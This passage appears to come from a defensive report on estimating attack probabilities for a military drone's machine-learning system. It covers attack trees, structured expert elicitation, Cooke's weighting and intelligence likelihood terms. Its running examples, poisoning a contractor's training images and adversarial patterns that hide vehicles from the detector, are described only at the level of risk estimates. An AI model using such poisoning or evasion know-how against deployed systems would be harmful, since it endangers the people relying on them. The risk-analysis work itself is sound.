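The 1 in 1,000,000 therefore appears to be a rate per person per year, and the 0.002 is the chance of an insider among the operators in one year. Over 24 months the chance would be about 0.004, and over 20 years of service about 0.04. If an analyst used 0.002 in a tree for the drone's whole service life, that leaf's probability would be too low by a factor of 20.

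The figure could instead be the chance that a given operator is already a spy on the day of the attack. That chance is the yearly rate multiplied by the length of a typical spying career. Jaros and colleagues could date 79 of the careers, of which 32 lasted two years or less and 68 lasted ten or less. If the average were four years, about four people in a million would be active at any time, before correcting for spies who escape detection.

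The count also fits some leaves better than others. Handing over an encryption key is much like the thefts that Jaros and colleagues studied, but sabotaging a drone is a different crime, which a thief may be unwilling to commit. Twelve of the 83 people worked for federal contractors, whom Bryant's workforce figure seems to leave out. Removing them would lower the rate by only about a seventh, but the contractor's staff are the relevant group for attack A, and estimating their rate would require a count of contractors.

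A larger problem is that the insider rate already includes the adversary's decisions, because it measures how often people turn, whether they volunteered (47 of the 83) or were recruited (24). Bryant's other leaves instead give the chance of success once the adversary has committed to a route. If a foreign intelligence service has decided to recruit one of the 50 people with the keys, its chance of success is presumably far higher than 0.0005. Multiplying the insider leaf by a separate attempt probability would count the adversary's reluctance twice.

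Design data can also mislead. Bryant's drone accepts only encrypted commands and flies home if it stops receiving them, so he assigns zero probability to the leaf where an attacker forces the link into an unencrypted mode. He keeps the leaf in the tree so that testers still consider it, and he acknowledges the case for using a small number instead. A small number is safer because a zero under an "and" makes the probability of the whole branch zero, whatever testers find out about the other steps.

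### A model of the experts

One of Bryant's leaves concerns an attacker who controls one device on the data bus and tries to attack another component through it. There are no historical data for this, so he builds a model from a survey of cyber test experts. The experts give a probability of success for each of 45 combinations of the attacker's goal (five options), the component's robustness (three) and the maturity of the developer's security engineering (three). An earlier version with more factors needed 720 questions, which was impractical.

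Bryant then fits a linear regression to find how much each factor adds to or subtracts from the probability. The regression gives a probability of 0.30 for an attacker writing malicious data to a component of average robustness whose developer concentrates on compliance.

Bryant cites a large body of research in which models of experts' answers have usually done better than the experts themselves. People often give different answers to the same question on different days, and the regression averages out much of this inconsistency. But it can't remove an error that the experts share. If they all think attacks on the data bus are twice as easy as they are, the regression will reproduce the mistake.

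A programme could use the same method for the effect of attack A. Combining three shares of altered images, three kinds of mark and three levels of screening would give 27 questions. Engineers could then check some of the answers by poisoning a copy of the model.

### Direct judgment and uncertainty

Bryant gets the probabilities for six leaves by asking experts directly. For one leaf, the estimate is a 7% chance that an adversary could take over the ground station through the military's secret-level network. He prefers 7% to "low" because people can argue about it and test it, though he does not believe it is exactly right. A better answer is a 90% interval, a range such as 1% to 15% that the expert thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Untrained people make these intervals too narrow.

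To carry intervals up the tree, Bryant uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value at random from each leaf's range, calculates the root, and repeats this many times. Attack A is simple enough to do by hand. Treat its three ranges as 90% intervals, assume that the errors are unrelated, and give each input a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The ranges span factors of 8, 5 and 3, and the range of the product spans a factor of

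exp(√((ln 8)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 3)²)) ≈ 17.

The 90% interval for A then runs from about 0.3% to 4.6%, much narrower than the 0.1% to 12% range between the corners, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together. But if the same cautious analyst supplied all three, the errors could well go in the same direction, and the corners would be a better guide. For comparison, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 or more is not unusual even in mature risk assessments of natural and industrial hazards.

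Bryant uses elasticity to find the leaves that matter most. Elasticity is usually the percentage change in the root divided by the percentage change in the leaf. In his tree, hardening the ground station against attacks over the secret network seems to help most. Elasticity can't rank the inputs to a plain product like attack A, since doubling any of the three doubles the result. The widths of the inputs' ranges are more useful here. The attempt probability spans a factor of 8 and contributes the most uncertainty, but tests can narrow only the estimates of access and effect.

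### Where a tree goes wrong

The "or" formula assumes that the attacker tries every route and that success on one is unrelated to success on another. An attacker who can make only one attempt would pick one route, so in the example with routes at 7% and 5%, the chance of success would be at most 7%, whereas the formula gives 11.65%.

Steps joined by "and" can be related too. Wiehe and Farnsworth's fictional company sends two drones with every urgent delivery, so an attacker has to bring down both. But Wiehe and Farnsworth note that the attacker needs to probe the defences of only one drone, and if the two are identical, malware that works on one will probably work on the other. So if malware has a 10% chance of working on each of two identical drones, its chance of working on both is close to 10%, whereas multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 would give 1%.

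A tree is easier to trace than a single score from 1 to 5 because a reader can see which leaves came from data and which from someone's opinion. Bryant also proposes building a track record by recording the tree's predictions before a cyber test and comparing them with the results, which is impossible if the prediction was "moderate". His example is hypothetical, though, and he leaves validation on real, complex systems to future research.

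### When the attacker chooses

The most serious objection to multiplying concerns the attacker's freedom to choose. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) examined methods for protecting US infrastructure against terrorism that multiply the chance of an attack by the chance that it succeeds and the harm it would do. One was RAMCAP, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA still describes as a product of these terms and two more, resilience and countermeasures. Cox objected that the formula ignores correlations among its terms. He added that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that defenders can't use the resulting scores to work out how best to divide their budget.

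Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence works well for flood risk, because the chance of high water does not depend on how weak the levees are. But an intelligent attacker looks for weak points, so the chance of an attempt depends on how likely it is to succeed. The National Research Council accepted the three factors as a sensible way to organise thinking about risk, but found their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

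Attack A can show how large the error might be. Suppose there is an even chance that the contractor is careless with its images. An attempt would gain access with probability 0.45 if the contractor is careless and 0.05 if it is careful, which averages 0.25. The state has scouted the contractor, so it attempts the attack with probability 0.25 if the contractor is careless and 0.05 if it is careful, which averages 0.15. Multiplying the averages gives 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75% for an attempt that gains access. The correct figure is

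0.5 × 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 5.75%.

With the 0.40 for effect, attack A comes to 2.3% instead of 1.5%.

Planners should correct this by conditioning each term on the ones before it. They should ask how likely access is given that this adversary has chosen to try, and how likely the effect is given that it has tried and got in. In the example, the chance of access given an attempt is 0.0575/0.15 = 38%, and 0.15 × 0.38 × 0.40 gives the correct 2.3%. The base figure of 0.25 for attack A is therefore right only if the expert who supplied it was thinking of cases where the state had decided to attack. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, assess the likelihood of a threat only after consequences and vulnerability, which makes it easier to allow for what an attacker would find attractive.

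The condition must also name the actor. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give a hypothetical record of two attack methods, here called X and Y, in which Y is about twice as likely to work for either of two groups. Elite attackers succeeded with X in 500 of 1,000 attempts (50%) and with Y in 10 of 11 (91%), while ordinary attackers succeeded with X in 5 of 100 (5%) and with Y in 100 of 1,000 (10%). When the groups are pooled, X looks more dangerous, with 505 successes in 1,100 attempts (46%) against 110 in 1,011 (11%) for Y, only because the elite attackers mostly used X. A defender who relied on the pooled figures and blocked X would push attackers towards the method that works better. Naming the actor in the event statement guards against this mistake, provided the estimate uses evidence from similar actors.

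Some analysts think the objection goes too far. Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article prompted Brown and Cox's, held that all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows and that terrorism is like natural hazards in this respect. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take account of information that only the attacker has. Conditioning is still useful in such cases. An analyst who doesn't know whether the contractor is careless can reason that an attempt would suggest it is, and raise the access figure above 0.25. But choosing 0.38 rather than 0.30 would require a guess about how well the state had scouted the contractor, and that guess belongs in the written estimate.

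As the National Research Council explains, interdependent terms can be multiplied once they are conditional, but this simple method can't represent how the terms change when the defender acts. Suppose the air force screens the contractor's images and cuts the access probability for attack A from 0.25 to 0.05. The probability of A falls to 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.3%, and perhaps further if the state hears about the screening and gives up. The state might then put more effort into the patterns for attack B. If the wartime attempt probability for B rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of B given war would rise from 6% to 8.4%. Cox recommends models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one. These models need evidence about what the adversary wants and can do. Without such a model, planners should at least re-estimate every term for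 both attacks whenever they consider a new defence.

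## Asking experts in a structured way

A real programme has to get the attempt probability for attack A from experts. A planner who asks only one intelligence analyst can't tell whether that analyst's guess is good. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' probability judgments. Several experts answer the same precisely worded question in private, compare their reasons and answer again. An analyst then combines their answers.

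In an elicitation, experts commit to their own numbers before they see anyone else's. This reveals where they disagree, and they will usually disagree a lot about the probability that an attack is attempted. A table-top exercise also gathers expert opinion, but its reviewers start from scores that somebody else has written.

### From choosing the panel to the final answers

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) gives detailed instructions for one such procedure. IDEA stands for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate". The guide is written for conservation scientists, who often have to estimate things they can't count, and most of the steps also suit a weapons programme.

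The coordinator starts by choosing a panel. For Attack A, the panel needs offensive cyber specialists to judge access, machine-learning engineers to judge effect, intelligence analysts who follow the hostile state, and drone operators who know what a crew would notice. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people, although a group improves little beyond 6 to 12. They advise against choosing by reputation, because age, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will judge well. Past performance on similar questions is a better guide, but coordinators rarely have a record of it.

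Everyone then receives the same dossier, with the event statement, a description of how the contractor collects and labels its images, and the steps of the attack. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) argues for working out that structure with the experts before asking for any probabilities, which take a lot of time to elicit. Hemming and colleagues would hold back past statistics and other background until after the first round, because people anchor on numbers they see, even irrelevant ones. This rule is hard to apply to intelligence reports, which are the main evidence on whether the state will try the attack and which some of the panel may lack the clearance to read. The analysts could draw on the reports in the first round, and the coordinator could give everyone a releasable summary before the discussion.

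Next, the experts practise by giving ranges for questions with known answers and checking how often the true value falls outside them. According to Bryant, this training teaches about 85% of people to give 90% intervals that contain the true value about 90% of the time.

In the first round, each expert privately gives the lowest plausible probability that the state will attempt attack A, then the highest, then a best guess. The best guess comes last because experts who start with one tend to build a narrow range around it. For quantities, the experts also state how sure they are that the range contains the true value, and the analyst rescales every range to the same confidence level. Suppose an engineer predicts that 6 of 20 altered images would pass the contractor's screening, with a range of 4 to 10, and is 60% sure of the range. To convert this to a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the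 distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, which gives 3 to 12.

The facilitator then shows the panel all the answers under code names and asks what could make the true figure high or low. The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to uncover different readings of the question and evidence that only some of them had. Afterwards, everyone answers again in private. In one of Hemming and colleagues' examples, experts estimated the density of a starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of them said 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14, so the discussion corrected a very large error, but the average was still more than twice the true figure.

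An elicitation of this kind takes two to six weeks once the questions are ready, and preparing them can take up to four months. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of meetings. A programme with 40 candidate attacks and three probabilities for each would need 120 answers from every expert, which would take at least six days. It would therefore have to ask the panel only about the few attacks whose ranking is in doubt.

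### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and the classical model

Delphi is the oldest of the well-known protocols. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s and that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. The experts give written estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the rounds continue until the answers converge. Anonymity keeps a general's rank from influencing a junior analyst's estimate. But experts who exchange only written summaries may take a long time to discover that they have understood "attempt" differently, so IDEA adds a discussion.

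In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make private judgments. A facilitator then helps the group agree on one probability distribution, meant to represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model does not require experts to talk to each other. The analyst tests them on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well.

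| Protocol | Contact between experts | Source of the final figure | Main risk for an attempt probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written summaries | Convergence over several rounds | Experts drift towards the middle without new evidence |
| IDEA | One discussion between two private rounds | Usually a plain average | Good and bad judges count equally |
| SHELF | A workshop | One distribution on which the group agrees | Rank and self-confidence sway the group |
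| Classical model | None needed | An average that favours high scorers | The test questions may not resemble the real one |

A programme can combine these methods, and the most promising combination for military AI adds Cooke's test questions to IDEA's private rounds and discussion. Hemming and colleagues themselves consider test questions the best check on experts when nobody can verify the answers that matter. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also calls for building calibration into elicitation for advanced AI.

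### How Cooke scores an expert

Seed questions are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts do not. Cooke (2016) describes how to score the experts' responses in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. For each seed question, an expert gives the three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, over many questions 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest.

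With N seed questions, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true answers that actually fall in the four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where an empty interval contributes zero. The result is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve that gives the chance of any size of mismatch arising by luck. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

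Suppose two engineers each answer ten seed questions. For the first, the four intervals contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true answers. The formula gives 1.5, and the calibration score is 0.68. The second engineer gives narrower ranges, and the intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3. Six of the ten answers lie outside what should be a 90% range, so the formula gives 15.0 and the score is about 0.002. (With only ten questions the chi-square curve is a rough approximation, since the expected count in each outer interval is half an answer.)

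An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke also measures information, which is how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. The flat distribution covers all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, plus a margin at each end. If rᵢ is the share of that whole span lying in interval i, the information score for one question is

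Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

and the analyst averages it over the seed questions. Take a question whose answer is a percentage, and let the span run from 0 to 100. The first engineer's quantiles are 5, 30 and 80, which score 0.15. The second's are 10, 20 and 40, which score 0.88.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score. If those information scores are typical, the first engineer gets 0.68 × 0.15 ≈ 0.10 and the second gets 0.0018 × 0.88 ≈ 0.0016. After rescaling so that the weights sum to one, the first gets about 98% of the weight. Cooke intends calibration to dominate in this way. Because calibration scores vary far more than information scores, often by orders of magnitude, being nearly six times as informative hardly helps the second engineer.

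Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one at which the combined distribution scores best on the seed questions. Cooke's method needs a cut-off so that, in the long run, experts can maximise their expected score only by giving their true beliefs.

An expert whose median was exactly right on all ten questions would score about 0.001 on the calibration test, worse than the overconfident engineer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that the test checks whether the true answers look like random draws from the expert's distributions, and this expert's true answers would all fall in the same interval. No real expert is that accurate, but the example shows that the score measures honesty about uncertainty more than closeness to the truth.

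### Whether the weights help

Experts differ enough in accuracy to make weighting worth trying. Colson and Cooke found, in *Expert Elicitation Using the Classical Model to Validate Experts*, that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate. That is much worse than Bryant's figure for people who had just finished calibration training, perhaps because such training tends to use general-knowledge questions, while the studies asked people about their own subjects.

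*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares performance weights with equal weights on the same 33 studies. Performance weights did better in all but one study when scored on the questions used to set them, which is unsurprising. For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored the results on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be 0.001.

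On the held-out questions, performance weights beat equal weights on calibration multiplied by information. They were somewhat less well calibrated but about twice as informative. A planner ranking attacks may care more about whether the median is accurate. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke review, found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions all come from re-splitting a few dozen studies, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

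Other researchers got less favourable results. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng extended the approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that this method is biased against performance weights, because omitting a question always gives more weight to the expert who was wrong about it. In their example, one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and their average is 0.5. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combined probability of the missing tail drops to 0.32.

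The coin argument is sound, and it weakens the negative results. Still, Cooke invented the method, and he and Colson evaluate it with the measure it is built on. They also report its failures, including a study of surgical procedures in San Diego where equal weights did better at every split. The method worked best when the panel included at least one well-calibrated expert, and neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted success. On this evidence, performance weights are worth calculating if a programme can write good seed questions. Otherwise, equal weights are a reasonable fallback.

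### Seed questions for attacks on AI

Red-team tests that have not yet taken place are the best source of seed questions. Before a test, the coordinator can ask the panel how many of 40 altered images will pass the contractor's screening, or what percentage of vehicles the model will miss once the testers add a certain pattern to recorded video. An audit of the contractor could supply other questions, such as how many accounts have permission to change labels. Each question should state what access the red team starts with, and nobody who designed the test should answer it. The 33 studies used between 7 and 17 seed questions, and a drone programme with 24 months before entry into service could generate that many. The coordinator could also use the tests that check an attack tree's predictions to score the experts who filled in its leaves.

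Questions that can be settled by testing, such as how many altered images will get past screening, are a fair check on experts' judgments of success. Predicting that number takes the same knowledge as estimating access for attack A, and a red team can repeat the test as often as the budget allows.

Judgments of intent are much harder to check. Whether the hostile state attempts attack A depends on a few officials, who will make the decision once or not at all and may conceal it. The coordinator could test analysts by asking how many intrusions at defence suppliers the national cyber agency will attribute to that state next year. An analyst who answers such questions well probably follows the state closely. But the count also depends on what the agency detects and chooses to publish, and an analyst could predict it well and still be wrong about a particular contractor. *Assessing Supply Chain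 Cyber Risks* (2019) used the classical model to weight security experts, with seed questions such as the number of new types of ransomware in the past year. That question tests whether experts keep up with criminal malware, which has little to do with a state's military plans.

If the seed questions all concern red-team results, a machine-learning engineer may receive most of the weight, even when estimating the probability of an attempt, where the engineer has no special knowledge. Programmes should therefore calculate separate weights for success and for intent. If there are no good seed questions on intent, equal weights are safer for the attempt probability.

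### Combining five answers about attack A

Suppose that after the second round, five experts put the probability that the state attempts attack A at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. If access and effect stay at 0.25 and 0.40, three common ways of combining the experts' estimates give these results.

| Pooling rule | Attempt probability | Chance that attack A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 1.0% |
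| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 1.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 21% | 2.1% |

The median, or middle answer, would stay at 10% if the highest estimate were 95% instead of 60%, so a planner who uses it is assuming that extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes than insights. Using the median limits the influence of an expert with unfounded views, but also that of an analyst who has read something the others haven't.

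The arithmetic mean is (2 + 5 + 10 + 30 + 60)/5 = 21.4%. It is the right estimate if each expert is equally likely to be the one who understands the situation. When the event is unlikely, high answers dominate the mean. Here the expert who answered 60% contributes 12 of the 21.4 percentage points, while the expert who answered 2% could switch to 0.1% and barely change the result.

For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

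(0.0204 × 0.0526 × 0.1111 × 0.4286 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.150, and 0.150/1.150 ≈ 13%.

The geometric mean of odds treats each answer as a weight of evidence for or against an attempt and averages the weights. Lowering one expert's answer from 2% to 0.1% therefore has a large effect, cutting the result to about 8%. An answer of zero would force the result to zero, so the coordinator has to forbid it. With this method, experts can also take new evidence into account before or after pooling and get the same result. Suppose a report appears that is twice as probable if the state is planning the attack as if it isn't. Doubling each expert's odds and then pooling gives 23%, and so does pooling first and then doubling. The arithmetic mean gives 31% if the odds are doubled first and 35% if the answers are pooled first.

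Taking the geometric mean of odds rather than probabilities matters because the results for "attempt" and "no attempt" should add up to 100%. If one expert puts the chance of an attempt at 1% and another at 99%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is about 10% for an attempt and also about 10% for no attempt. With odds, the pooled figure is 50% for each.

The arithmetic mean is the most defensible rule for dividing up test time, since the aim is to reduce expected loss and any of the five experts could be right. All three rules rank attack A above attack B, whose overall probability is 0.3%, so the choice of rule is less important than it seems. A would rank below B only if the probability of an attempt were under 3%, which one of the five experts believes. The planner can see this from the five individual answers but not from a single pooled figure.

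Ranges need different treatment. IDEA analysts usually average the lower bounds and then the upper bounds. If one expert's 90% range for a probability is 1% to 5% and another's is 30% to 60%, this gives 15.5% to 32.5%, most of which both experts consider improbable. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a range from about 1% to nearly 60%, which reflects the disagreement. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of their 33 studies, averaging quantiles in this way gave ranges whose calibration a statistical test would reject at the 5% level. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the problem and keep the method for its simplicity, but a military programme has the resources for the better calculation.

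### What cyber elicitations have found

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that followed the IDEA protocol. Experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. To convey how capable the model was, the researchers showed the experts the hardest task it could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They repeated the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

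Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and 7 answered every question. They excluded two experts' responses because those experts had misread the question, even though everyone had attended the same introduction. The average estimated chance of success was 30–35% with models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Individual estimates varied widely. The experts had been told at the start that the chance of success without a language model was 25%, a figure from an earlier forecasting study. The low estimates are close to that figure, either because the models helped little or because the experts anchored on it. Withholding the figure from half the panel would have shown which explanation was right.

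Two papers describe what appears to be the same exercise with 39 British security professionals. According to *Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* (2016), GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, selected the participants, who rated 26 components from 0 to 100 for how hard each would be to attack or evade unnoticed. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) explains that the organisers drew participants from seven groups, including penetration testers and software architects, to find out whether specialisms differ in how much their members agree. A military AI programme should copy that design but ask for probabilities instead of ratings, so that it can check the answers against test results.

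None of these exercises checked its estimates against real attacks. The closest thing to a scored panel on adversaries is a terrorism study, one of Colson and Cooke's 33, in which seven experts answered ten seed questions. The best expert had a calibration score of only 0.02. Combining the experts' answers with equal weights raised the score to 0.06, and weighting them by performance raised it to 0.39. These scores cover only the seed questions, so they don't show how well the panel could predict terrorists' decisions.

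### Language models on the panel

Language models can answer the same questions in minutes. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different expert personas and had them estimate how well AI agents would score on three sets of hacking tasks. The panel saw the other agents' results and predicted the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. Predicting the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, most of the skill disappeared, so the models were using what they knew about the agents.

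The ranges did less well, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. The task was also easier than a planner's, because predicting one agent's score from the scores of 20 similar agents is close to having a base rate, which military AI lacks.

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three human elicitations, including that of Murray and colleagues, and the models agreed with the human panels on most quantities. This is only supporting evidence, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows whether the humans were correct. In a study of ransomware, the models and the people disagreed consistently. The models' written reasons showed that the question was unclear about what the experts should assume had already happened, and the estimates became consistent after the researchers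 clarified it. This suggests that a coordinator could test the wording of questions on language models before putting them to a dozen specialists.

Personas simulated by a language model are a poor substitute for the specialists. Five personas running on one model share its training data and therefore its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. They also lack access to the classified reporting on the hostile state. A programme could address this by running a model on a secret network, and two freely downloadable models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did as well as the leading commercial ones. But both come from Chinese companies, which would rule them out for many Western armed forces, especially for a question about poisoned training data.

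### How panels go wrong

Human experts share sources too. If everyone on the panel has read the same threat report, they may agree because the report persuaded them all. Suppose the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. Then the average of n experts is only as reliable as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 12 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 12/6.5, or fewer than two. The warning sign is the same citation turning up in most of the written reasons. Adding more people from the same community barely helps, while one person with different sources may help a good deal.

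Famous demonstrations cause a related error. An expert who has seen a sticker fool a road-sign recogniser can easily picture evasion, and so may rate an attempt as likely. An expert whose reasons are all about whether the attack works hasn't addressed whether the hostile state would try it. The facilitator can ask what the state would gain from attack A that it couldn't get with less money or effort.

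Seed questions reveal overconfidence, as they did for the second engineer. False consensus is harder to spot because it looks like real agreement. If the range of the five answers for attack A narrowed from 2–60% in the first round to 10–20% in the second, the coordinator should check the record for new evidence that changed people's minds. If there is none, the experts probably just deferred to one another, and the first-round range is the better guide to uncertainty.

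Some experts also have a stake in the answer. The contractor's engineer has a reason to call its image store secure, and a company that sells screening software benefits if poisoning looks likely. Without these experts, the panel may lose its best technical knowledge, so the analyst should keep them, record their interests and recalculate without their answers. If the expert who answered 60% works for the screening company, leaving that answer out lowers the arithmetic mean from 21% to 12%, and the geometric mean of odds from 13% to 8%. If the ranking stays the same without the interested experts, their bias did not affect it.

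### How well a panel's estimate stands up

An elicited probability is easy to trace if the coordinator keeps the dossier, both rounds of answers and the written reasons. A reader can then find the argument behind an estimate of 60%, for example, and dispute it. But that argument may rest on an expert's impression, which the reader can't trace any further.

Red-team results can be used to check, within months, a panel's estimates of whether attacks would succeed. For estimates of whether attacks will be attempted, there is evidence from other fields that structured methods beat unstructured ones, but no scored record of experts predicting whether states will attack military AI. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) describes expert estimates as an exploratory first step, or as a prior that measurements later update. This works well for access and effect, but measurements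 of intent may never become available.

A second panel could easily produce a different number. If the five experts are a random sample from a large community of similar people, and the logarithms of their odds follow a bell curve, the 90% interval for the whole community's pooled odds, converted to probabilities, runs from about 3% to 43%. Twenty experts with the same spread would narrow this to roughly 7% to 22%. As with table-top scores, running two separate panels would show the difference between them directly, and the programme should treat that difference as the minimum uncertainty in its estimate.

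The estimate also describes the adversary as it was on the day of the elicitation. But unlike a count of past attacks, a panel can estimate how likely an attempt would be under different conditions, such as if the air force announced that it screens the images or if it screened them in secret. The coordinator should ask about these cases in the same session, since reconvening the panel after each change of defence would take weeks.

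## Using intelligence on adversary intent and capability

The panel's hardest question about attack A was whether the hostile state would try it. Intelligence agencies usually have the best evidence on this, in reports that most of the panel may never see. A test planner can ask the agencies what the state can do and what it wants to do. They answer in a fixed vocabulary, which the planner can easily misread without knowing the rules behind it.

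### What a programme can request

In the United States the main intelligence product is the validated online lifecycle threat report, or VOLT. The Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) calls it the authoritative threat assessment for a specific programme. A steering group of programme staff, intelligence officers and testers first agrees on the system's critical components and the relevant threats, and a military intelligence centre then writes the report. A planner worried about poisoning should get the contractor's image store onto the list of critical components, because the centre may otherwise never look at it.

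Major acquisitions and programmes on the oversight list of the Pentagon's director of operational testing must have a VOLT. Other programmes can ask for one, but the agencies may be too busy to write it. An intelligence analyst in the programme office can instead write a tailored brief from finished intelligence, public sources and raw reports. Nobody validates such a brief, but the Department of Defense considers it better in many cases than no threat intelligence. The planner should ask which of its statements rest on validated reports. An analyst who knows how the drone's model is trained can at least avoid the generalities that make standard briefs of so little use.

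A technology targeting risk assessment covers, country by country, the risks to a programme's critical information, technologies and sites such as laboratories and factories, so it is a likely place to find signs that the hostile state is interested in the contractor. A critical intelligence parameter is a threshold in a foreign capability beyond which the US system may no longer be effective. For attack B, the threshold might be a pattern that hides a vehicle from detectors like the drone's at three kilometres. If the state passes the threshold, the programme manager has to convene a board to decide what to do. A breach is strong evidence that attack B could succeed, but much weaker evidence that the army would use the pattern.

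The planner needs to check which period these products cover. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires programmes to concentrate on the threat projected for at least ten years after the system first becomes operational. The drone is 24 months from service, so its threat report would concentrate on the threat at least twelve years from now. That suits designers, who want the drone to survive throughout a long service life. But attack A would be over before the drone flew, so the planner has to ask separately about the next 24 months.

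The request should contain the event statement, so that analysts can answer with a probability. An example is "How likely is it that this state will try to alter the contractor's training images in the next 24 months, assuming no war?" If the request is only "What is the AI threat to this drone?", analysts are likely to write an essay instead.

### Reading the probability words

US intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. When analysts express a likelihood in words, they must use one of two sets of terms, and each term stands for a range of probabilities. The last column below gives the chance that attack A succeeds, which is the range multiplied by the base figures for access and effect (0.25 × 0.40).

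| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability of an attempt | Chance that attack A succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | 0.1–0.5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | 0.5–2% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | 2–4.5% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | 4.5–5.5% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | 5.5–8% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | 8–9.5% |
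| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | 9.5–9.9% |

In an intelligence assessment, "unlikely" may mean a 45% chance, which many readers would not guess. An attempted attack with that probability deserves a lot of test time.

Readers also find it hard to combine these terms. Suppose an analyst calls an attempt "unlikely", gives access a "roughly even chance" and calls the effect "likely". Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives 0.20 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 5%, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.80 ≈ 20%. The whole attack is therefore "very unlikely", which is a lower probability than any of the three terms suggests.

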